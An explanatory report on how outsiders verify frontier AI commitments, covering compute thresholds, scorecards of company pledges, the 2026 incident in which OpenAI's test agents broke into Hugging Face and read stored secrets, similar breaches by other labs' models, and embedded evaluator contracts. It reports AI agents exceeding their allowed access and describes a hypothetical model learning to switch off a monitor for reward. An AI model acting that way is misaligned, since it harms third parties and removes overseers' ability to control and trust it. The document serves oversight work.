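# How to check whether AI developers and states keep their commitments on frontier AI

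## What does it mean to verify a commitment on AI?

Verifying a commitment on artificial intelligence (AI) means checking whether a company or government does what it promised, using evidence that does not rest on its word. These commitments concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Those companies, and the governments that host them, have promised to test models before release, guard them against theft, disclose what they find and, in some cases, limit what they build. Some of these promises are voluntary pledges and others are legal duties. Researchers have also drafted treaties under which rival states would check on each other.

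Suppose a developer (a company or state body that trains frontier models) promises to test each new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. That promise is a commitment, and running the tests is compliance. If the developer announces in a blog post that it ran them, the post is a self-report, or declaration. An outsider who goes through the test records and questions the staff to check whether the developer complied is verifying the commitment. This verifier could be an auditor, a regulator or an inspector from another state. Even if the developer complies fully, the tests may not make an attack any less likely. Whether they do is a question of the commitment's effectiveness.

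*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification tools as those that give one party "greater confidence" that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. That confidence rarely amounts to proof. Responding to a violation is a separate task, called enforcement.

### Models, compute and thresholds

An AI model of this kind is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both take compute, meaning calculating work and the specialised chips that do it, and frontier AI uses very large amounts of it. *Verifying International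 Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not had formal peer review, treats AI work as "large-scale" when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months.

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed as the number of these operations it performs per second. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the right order of magnitude for Nvidia's H100, would take about 317 years to perform 10²⁵ operations at full speed. Ten thousand of these chips would take about twelve days. The H100 is such a common reference that analysts convert mixed stocks of chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same performance.

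The 10²⁵ figure matters because it is a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The European Commission's *Article 51* page explains that, under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and extra duties follow. Training a model with one billion parameters, tiny by current standards, takes roughly a hundredth of that, according to the Commission guidelines covered in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Thresholds have a more demanding role in treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to police AI chips, defines the threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, so a verifier has to account for everything above it. In both cases, regulators use compute as a proxy for danger because they can count compute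 but not danger.

### What the promise is about

A commitment can bind a company or a state. It can concern a process, a property of a model, a quantity of compute or an outcome in the world. Whether anyone can check a commitment depends most on which of these it concerns.

Testing before release is a process. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them (text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The evidence would be dated test records, computer logs and some proof that the company released the same model it tested. It is fairly easy to establish that a test took place, but judging whether it was a good test takes an expert. The companies also promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, before the next summit in France,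 and anyone could check online whether they had done so.

Other parts of the Seoul text are much harder to verify. The companies agreed not to deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds, and the text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". That principle is right, but each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can tell whether a company has crossed a threshold that it defined vaguely. A promise to build AI that helps "address the world's greatest challenges" cannot be verified at all, because no conduct would clearly count as breaking it.

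The best recent example of a commitment about a property of a model is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI), a voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed in September 2026 (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Most of the Accord concerns process, including internal controls, an internal oversight team, an external auditor and a board committee (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). But one clause commits companies to ensuring that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A single break-in would show that a model lacks this property, but even a thousand clean tests would not prove that it has it, because the model might still misbehave in circumstances nobody had tested. The word "unintended" also makes the clause hard to verify.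 A verifier would need a record, written in advance, of what the company allowed the model to do, to compare with logs of what it did. Without that record, the company could decide afterwards what it had intended. The Accord also does not prescribe a common auditor or testing method, so companies could be tested in quite different ways.

Quantities are easier to verify, up to a point. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider whose model meets or will meet the EU's compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and include its compute estimate and the method behind it. The figure is therefore self-reported at first. Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, objected that it is unclear how the Commission plans to audit such figures.

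There is at least a way to cross-check them. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, part of the EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, present one method that starts from the hardware and another that starts from the model's parameters. The usual rule of thumb for the parameter method is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. Imagine a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data:

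6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time. If the developer used 20,000 chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 40% of their top speed, the run should have lasted about 17 days. An outsider who learns from electricity or staffing records that it lasted 40 days has good reason to ask why. The explanation may be innocent, since chips break down and developers restart runs, but the outsider can now check the declared number against separate evidence.

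Commitments about outcomes in the world are the hardest to verify. On 4 March 2026, seven technology companies accepted a pledge which, in the wording of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), guarantees that the energy needs of data centres "will not increase household electricity costs". Household bills rise for many reasons, including fuel prices and storm repairs. Checking the guarantee would therefore require an estimate of what bills would have been without the data centres, and honest economists could disagree on that estimate. The same pledge contains narrower promises, summarised by the American Public Power Association, to build, bring or buy new power supply and to pay for grid upgrades. These are easier to check because they produce contracts, invoices and filings, but the companies could well keep them all and household bills could still rise. The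 pledge is nonbinding, and according to a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, utilities and regulators are responsible for putting it into practice.

Commitments between states can be even vaguer, and one between the US and China currently leaves nothing to verify. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* describe two different rules: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that use AI, and no "major military operation" should start without a human. No written text can settle which is right because, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement appeared in none of the statements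 released after the talks. It is also unclear whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved, and the evidence would be in command systems that neither army is likely to open to inspection.

The two governments have also agreed on a more practical process, a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, which Bessent described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A test call would show that the channel works. But to check whether each side reports every serious incident, a verifier would have to know about any that went unreported.

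### False alarms and missed violations

Even when a rule is well worded, measurements are imperfect, so the verifier may accuse a party that kept the rule (a false alarm) or clear one that broke it (a missed violation).

Suppose a treaty capped training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a verifier could measure any run to within 20%. A lawful run of 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP might then measure 1.08 × 10²⁵, leading the verifier to accuse an honest state. An unlawful run of 1.15 × 10²⁵ might measure 0.92 × 10²⁵ and pass. The verifier can choose which readings trigger an accusation. If it acts only on readings above 1.2 × 10²⁵, it will never accuse an honest party, but a run of almost 1.5 × 10²⁵ could escape detection. If it acts on any reading above 0.8 × 10²⁵, it will catch every violation, but will sometimes accuse parties that used little more than two thirds of their allowance. Only a more accurate measurement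 reduces both kinds of error at once. Baker and colleagues consider only very large uses of compute partly because methods that rely on sampling and approximation may struggle to tell a small violation from noise.

### Why a developer's own report is weak evidence

The easiest way to measure a model's abilities is to ask its developer. One problem is that the developer chooses which abilities to test, how hard to test them and which results to publish. A company that runs ten tests can publish only the eight that went well without lying. The Seoul text leaves room for this by letting companies withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The exemption is sensible, since a safety report should not explain how to build a weapon, but it means readers cannot tell whether an omission is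 justified or merely convenient.

Companies also have a motive to make their systems look safe. Good news about safety helps them sell products and avoid regulation, and disclosing bad news may give an advantage to a rival that kept quiet. Baker and colleagues argue that competition pushes even well-meaning developers to give less weight to risks that fall on others.

A developer can also be honestly mistaken. Its tests may miss an ability that users discover within a week, or its engineers may misread their own logs. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case for outside checks therefore does not depend on assuming that developers are dishonest.

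Self-reports are still useful. An admission that goes against the developer's own interests is more credible than a boast. A verifier can also test a precise declaration ("we trained this model on these chips between these dates"), and anything that later contradicts it is evidence.

### Declared and undeclared activity

A declaration can contain something wrong or leave something out. Baker and colleagues base their scheme on this distinction, starting from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear inspections. The verifier has to establish that the declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The scheme divides each goal in two, giving four sub-goals labelled 1A, 1B, 2A and 2B.

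A tax return illustrates the ways a developer or state can break a commitment on AI. Suppose a self-employed plumber declares her income and expenses, and the tax office checks whether she has paid what she owes. She may have invented some of the figures. The return may also be unlawful even though the figures are true, because she has openly deducted a family holiday as a business expense. Baker and colleagues call the equivalent in AI "honest but non-compliant". For example, a developer might truthfully declare its training data and hope that nobody notices the prohibited biological sequences in it. The plumber may also have left cash jobs out of her books, or she may own a second business that the tax office doesn't know about.

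| Sub-goal | The plumber's tax return | The AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: the declaration is accurate | Invoices and bank statements match the stated income | The developer trained and ran its models as it declared |
| 1B: what it declares is allowed | The law permits the deductions | The models, data and code meet the rule, for example by passing a required test |
| 2A: nothing is missing at known sites | No cash jobs outside the books | No secret training run on chips in a declared data centre |
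| 2B: there are no unknown sites | No second business or hidden account | No hidden data centre, and no large scattered stock of chips |

If all four sub-goals are met, they leave no room for a large violation. If one fails, the other three may not help much, because a cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to get caught. Say a verifier has a 90% chance of catching a violation under three of the sub-goals and a 20% chance under the fourth. Its real chance is then about 20%, and money spent on raising the other three to 99% is wasted. But Baker and colleagues note that the weakly guarded route may be so expensive that the cheat prefers another (a secret data centre costs far more than a doctored log). A cheat may also spread a violation over several routes so that each part looks too small to matter, so they suggest lower thresholds for each sub-goal.

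The labels help in reading other proposals, which tend to cover one sub-goal well and leave out another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on recording the data that passes in and out of a data centre, uses the same labels. It concentrates on 1A and 2A and excludes 2B entirely. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for repeating declared computations to check whether the declarations were true, which is a 1A check. Where no method gives enough assurance, operators would have to switch the chips off. This rule is meant to avoid missing a violation, even if it causes many false alarms.

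AI verification is less developed today than the comparison with tax suggests. Tax offices get information from employers and banks as well as from the taxpayer, and they can compel answers. Rival states have no such arrangement for AI. Developers will also resist any check that exposes a model's weights, because the weights, unlike a plumber's invoices, are close to being the whole value of the business.

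Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for compute and do not claim that it covers, for instance, a company's general cybersecurity. But its logic also applies to simpler commitments. If a developer has committed to testing every model before using it, an outsider can ask for the test records of the models it has announced and judge whether the tests were any good. But the developer may also be running an unannounced model internally, which an outsider who examines only the products on sale will not find.

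## What do companies' own reports show, and what do they miss?

Outsiders usually have to start with a developer's own publications to check whether it keeps its promises. Researchers have reviewed these publications company by company for one set of promises.

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Their promises included attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what their models can do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether they followed through. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

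The commitments are too vague to score directly, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment. That made 480 decisions across 16 companies. For each, they searched the company's own blog posts, technical reports and policies, and ignored press coverage and leaks. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team settled the other 117, which were open to argument largely because the commitments were vague.

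### One score by hand

The commitment on weight security has three indicators. OpenAI earned a point on the first, cybersecurity for the weights, because it had described secure research environments built partly to protect them. The second asks for a programme to detect threats from insiders, and the researchers found no evidence of one. OpenAI earned the third point, for limiting access to staff who need it, by describing an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including the weights. Its score is therefore:

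(1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 67%

Across all eight commitments, OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 52% in Wang and colleagues' published version and about 53% in a longer version. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero.

Anthropic also scored 67% on weight security, but it missed a different point. It had described tools for managing access without stating that they restrict access to the weights in particular. The researchers gave it a zero on that point because they couldn't find such a statement in a policy document. They don't claim that Anthropic lets every employee copy its weights, and it almost certainly doesn't.

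### How the study treats silence

A zero can mean that the researchers found weak evidence or none. Either way the company gets no credit, even though only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required it to publish anything. A company that took all three security measures but didn't disclose them would score 0%, while a company that described all three in a policy and then ignored the policy would score 100%.

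The study therefore measures disclosure, and it can make a company's conduct look better or worse than it is. Companies have the strongest case for withholding details about security, since those details can help attackers. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so companies can disclose some information without helping attackers.

Generous marking creates the opposite error. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something that contradicted them. The rule is consistent, but the resulting point is weak evidence that Meta protects children.

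Some companies also got points for commitments that did not apply to them. Palantir, which the researchers did not consider a frontier developer, received full marks by default for weight security in the detailed tables, which give an average of 23% for that commitment. The headline figure of 17% counts Palantir as zero instead. Watermarking, which means marking audio and images as made by AI, averaged 92%, partly because companies whose models produce neither received full marks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) repeats the finding that companies did best on such measures, apparently from this study. The ranking holds even without those companies, because the eight that make audio or images averaged 84%.

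Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74%, while other companies averaged 41%. The members may behave better, or they may just have more practice at writing safety documents. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which.

The same difficulty arose with the AI Elections Accord, which 27 technology companies signed in February 2024, promising to act against deceptive AI content about elections. In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, examined three occasions on which the companies could report progress. About 85% of them gave some information to a US senator who asked, but fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. The accord had no agreed metrics and no way for outsiders to audit the companies' claims, so the Brennan Center had to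 take the answers at face value, and the highest rating it gave was "commitment met per self-report".

Those answers varied a lot in quality. Google reported a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers, which an auditor could confirm with the recipient. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, which nobody could confirm or refute. The Brennan Center wants signatories of any future accord to pay into a common fund for independent audits.

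### What has changed since the study

Attention has moved from the White House pledges to the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul in 2024. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, and by November 2025 eight of the twenty had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six of the eight, including Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The other two appear to be IBM and Samsung, which signed at Seoul but are on neither the paper's list of companies with frameworks nor its list of companies without them.

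Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would still score only 54%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

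Most companies qualified their commitments to important actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one, even if it never pauses.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. A verifier who checked the model against the final version would find no breach of those thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and test results), although it had committed to share such results.

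The newest broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral objected, in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, that the method doesn't suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify. The objection has some merit, since the Index grades safety practice in general and a low mark doesn't necessarily mean a broken promise. For example, one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which none of them had promised to do.

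On the Seoul commitments, the Index found that Mistral and Z.ai still had not published a framework. It lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", but this comes from Anthropic's own answer to a survey. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful.

It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. A company can improve its compliance record by promising less, so a fair scorecard has to keep old versions of the pledges and mark companies against what they promised at the time.

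There are more documents than in 2024 and more people grading them, but the grades are still based mostly on what companies choose to disclose.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is a model that can take actions on a computer by itself.) The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI had not intended any of this. The case is a good test of self-reporting because Hugging Face noticed the attack independently, so its records can be compared with OpenAI's.

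Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet without permission | An internal team notices around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that it can continue |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of an internal server | Responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of the server, and shut it down |
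| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests | The leaders responsible for incidents have not grasped how much the agents are communicating |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI has not detected the break-in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI has not connected the attack with its own tests |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | It still has not made the connection |
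| 19 July | A further alert concerns activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company | The two companies' records match, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms the order of the two announcements. Hugging Face had caught the attack, contained it, and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

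When OpenAI knew about the attack depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. Someone there had seen agents on the internet without permission almost seven weeks before the attack. Six days before the attack, responders knew that something had gone badly wrong on an internal server. But the company didn't connect its agents with the break-in until a week after the break-in ended. If a regulator had asked senior management on 17 July whether OpenAI's models had attacked anyone, they might have honestly but wrongly said no.

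Once OpenAI had made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and published a first account the next day (OpenAI, 2026). This was very prompt reporting. OpenAI would have had little trouble meeting a rule that requires developers to report an incident within a set number of days of discovering it, because most of the delay came before the discovery. In a survey before the attack, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. The public therefore benefited from a disclosure that OpenAI's own policy did not require.

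The scorecards could not have reflected this problem. The *AI Safety Index* stopped collecting evidence eight days after an OpenAI team first noticed it, and gave OpenAI the highest grade in the risk assessment category, a C+. The reviewers could read about the company's tests and outside testers, but not about an odd event inside a research system.

OpenAI's later technical report was much fuller and includes facts that hurt the company. In it, OpenAI discloses the warnings of May, June and early July, and concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. But outsiders still depend on OpenAI for most of what they know about what happened before 11 July. OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them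 to examine only 7 to 13 July. Those dates exclude all three early warnings and the days in which OpenAI worked out what had happened.

The agents may also have put the evidence at risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. This doesn't show that they altered any records. But self-reports depend on logs, and a developer whose models can access its monitoring tools has to establish that the logs are intact before anyone else can rely on them.

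### Cases that developers found themselves

In another incident this year, involving Australia's Medicare portal, the access took place in June and was discovered in August, and the Australian government learned of it in September. The delay between discovery and notice could have been anywhere from a day to two months. This delay matters because a developer may be unable to avoid discovering an incident late, but it chooses how long to wait before reporting what it has found.

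On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that it had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A working system of self-reporting should produce disclosures like this, but the tests dated back to April, so up to about three months passed before the public heard. The announcement also came nine days after OpenAI's. Meta has since reported similar behaviour by its models, according to Axios. The Hugging Face attack may have prompted both companies to search their records or to publish what they already had, but the dates alone don't show which.

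The number of known incidents is a poor guide to how many occurred. A company that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes the results will look worse than one that never searches. If scorecards simply deduct marks for each incident, they will penalise companies for searching and publishing, which they should encourage.

A better measure would compare two independently compiled lists. Suppose developers find ten break-ins by their own models, victims find eight by AI agents, and four appear on both lists. The developers have found half of the incidents on the victims' list. If they find half of all incidents, there were 20 in total. The two lists cover 14 of these, so six went unnoticed. The true number would probably be higher, because obvious break-ins are likely to appear on both lists and hard-to-detect ones on neither. The estimate also requires victims to record incidents, as Hugging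 Face did, before the developer tells them what happened.

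## What can outside evaluators inside a company establish?

Around 26 May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission, but outsiders learned of this only after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with almost as much access as employees, so they might see such a warning before the company decides whether to disclose it.

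The idea of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies went from pledge to contract in about two months. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. The first step in his plan was to place independent evaluators inside the companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a matching pledge the same day. According to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

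Anthropic's first partner, announced within about a week, was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Talks with the nonprofits were harder. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said the difficulty is that the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence about a model's risks (Reuters, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

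On 15 October, Anthropic announced its terms with METR, the nonprofit that had examined part of the Hugging Face incident. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its terms with METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models work covertly against their developers), Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings) and the research nonprofit Transluce.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

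Outside evaluators have typically received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this misses serious problems. First, developers use models internally long before releasing them, and a model could do damage during that time, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, the danger also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model and what staff do when an alarm goes off. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

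Apollo is right that examining the finished model would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because it took place during an internal test, after staff had misjudged several alerts. An embedded evaluator might not have prevented it either, because OpenAI's own responders had all the access they needed and still advised that the test could continue.

Outside testers also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess the Astra model before its release, but got four and narrowed its assessment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports these figures from SecureBio's disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. An evaluator who works inside the company while a model is being trained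 doesn't have to do all the work in the week before launch.

### What the contracts allow

The closest comparison is between METR's arrangement at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI. The fullest accounts of METR's arrangement come from NDTV and from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. For Apollo's, the table draws on Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and on terms that the blogger Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

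| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information that raises security, intellectual property or technical problems |
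| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR's team like colleagues | OpenAI approves the staff, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
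| If they disagree | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers | Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms are more generous. The largest exception to what it shares is model architecture, the design of the model itself, because the same evaluators may work for its rivals and Anthropic fears leaks. It says it will generally try to share architecture when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. Other METR researchers cannot see what the embedded team sees, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

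Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators, with different levels of access and freedom to publish. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. METR is in the top tier, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the middle tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic decides whether the outside review of one of the most serious risks is published. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

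OpenAI's most unusual term bars Apollo from publishing a claim on an employee's word alone. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can look for the gap in the logs to establish this independently, or it can ask OpenAI for a formal attestation (an official statement confirming it). If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

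This rule has some merit because engineers misremember things, and a company can later be caught out if its official statement is false. But it also lets OpenAI keep an awkward fact out of a report if the only evidence is an employee's account. Readers might learn little more than that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

Among OpenAI's other evaluators, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date (reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward), and it can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. It will publish some findings, but Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting, and he seems to be right. Transluce will examine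 whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate. In 2027 it plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Of all these tasks, that study comes closest to checking a commitment, because safety frameworks are supposed to govern release decisions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four evaluators at OpenAI had very narrow access. Only two seemed able to talk to employees, she said, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging safety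 claims.

Both descriptions can be true, since evaluators can have deep access to one training run and still not see most of the company. But Altman promised employee-like access, and few employees need clearance to speak to a colleague. Mowshowitz concludes that the contracts fall short of the pledge but welcomes them as valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to commission. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, presents them as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, which are weaker than Altman's pledge.

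The difference in access affects which violations an evaluator can find. Apollo can check the activity that OpenAI shows it. If OpenAI were running an unannounced model outside the agreed scope, Apollo would be unlikely to find it. METR's team at Anthropic might learn of a similar model there by talking to people at work.

### Following one claim through

An evaluator inside a company could spend months reading documents without reaching a conclusion. OpenAI and Apollo have tried to avoid this by organising the work around claims. The developer's position becomes a definite statement about safety, and the evaluator looks for evidence that would confirm or refute it. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims, which amount to this:

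1. Nothing in the training rewarded models for subversion.
2. Even demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. No model has tried it while OpenAI's own staff were using it.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Subversion here means that a model works against the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned with its developer's intentions and under control.

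METR had already tried something similar with Anthropic. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For the review, METR read five passages missing from the public version of the report and a draft of an internal review, and received Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions.

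The claim about training shows how such a check can work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grading program scores each attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can therefore learn bad behaviour that nobody intended to teach it, if that behaviour happens to score well.

To check whether a model learned bad lessons in training, Apollo Research needs records of that training. OpenAI has agreed to provide selected models and checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training), relevant training data, evaluation results, records of changes made to the training, and behaviour its monitors flagged. In an earlier proposal for "training-run assessments", Apollo also listed the reward signals, the exercises in which the model practised, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

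In a hypothetical training exercise, a model has to repair a program while a monitor watches it and slows the computer down. In 10,000 attempts, the model switches the monitor off 400 times. Those attempts score 0.9 on average, because the repair finishes in time, and the others average 0.6. Training on these scores will tend to teach the model to switch monitors off. Apollo could then test checkpoints from before and after the exercise. If the earlier checkpoint disables the monitor in 4% of attempts and the later one in 15%, that is strong evidence against the claim. If disabling the monitor had scored no better than leaving it on, the exercise would be consistent with the claim.

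A single exercise that rewarded subversion is enough to refute the claim that none did, but confirming the claim is much harder. If the training used 10,000 exercises and 20 of them rewarded subversion, an evaluator who examined 300 chosen at random would have about a 54% chance of missing all 20. A targeted search, such as one that starts with the exercises in which monitors raised an alarm, would do better, but it would tend to find the kinds of subversion that somebody had already thought of.

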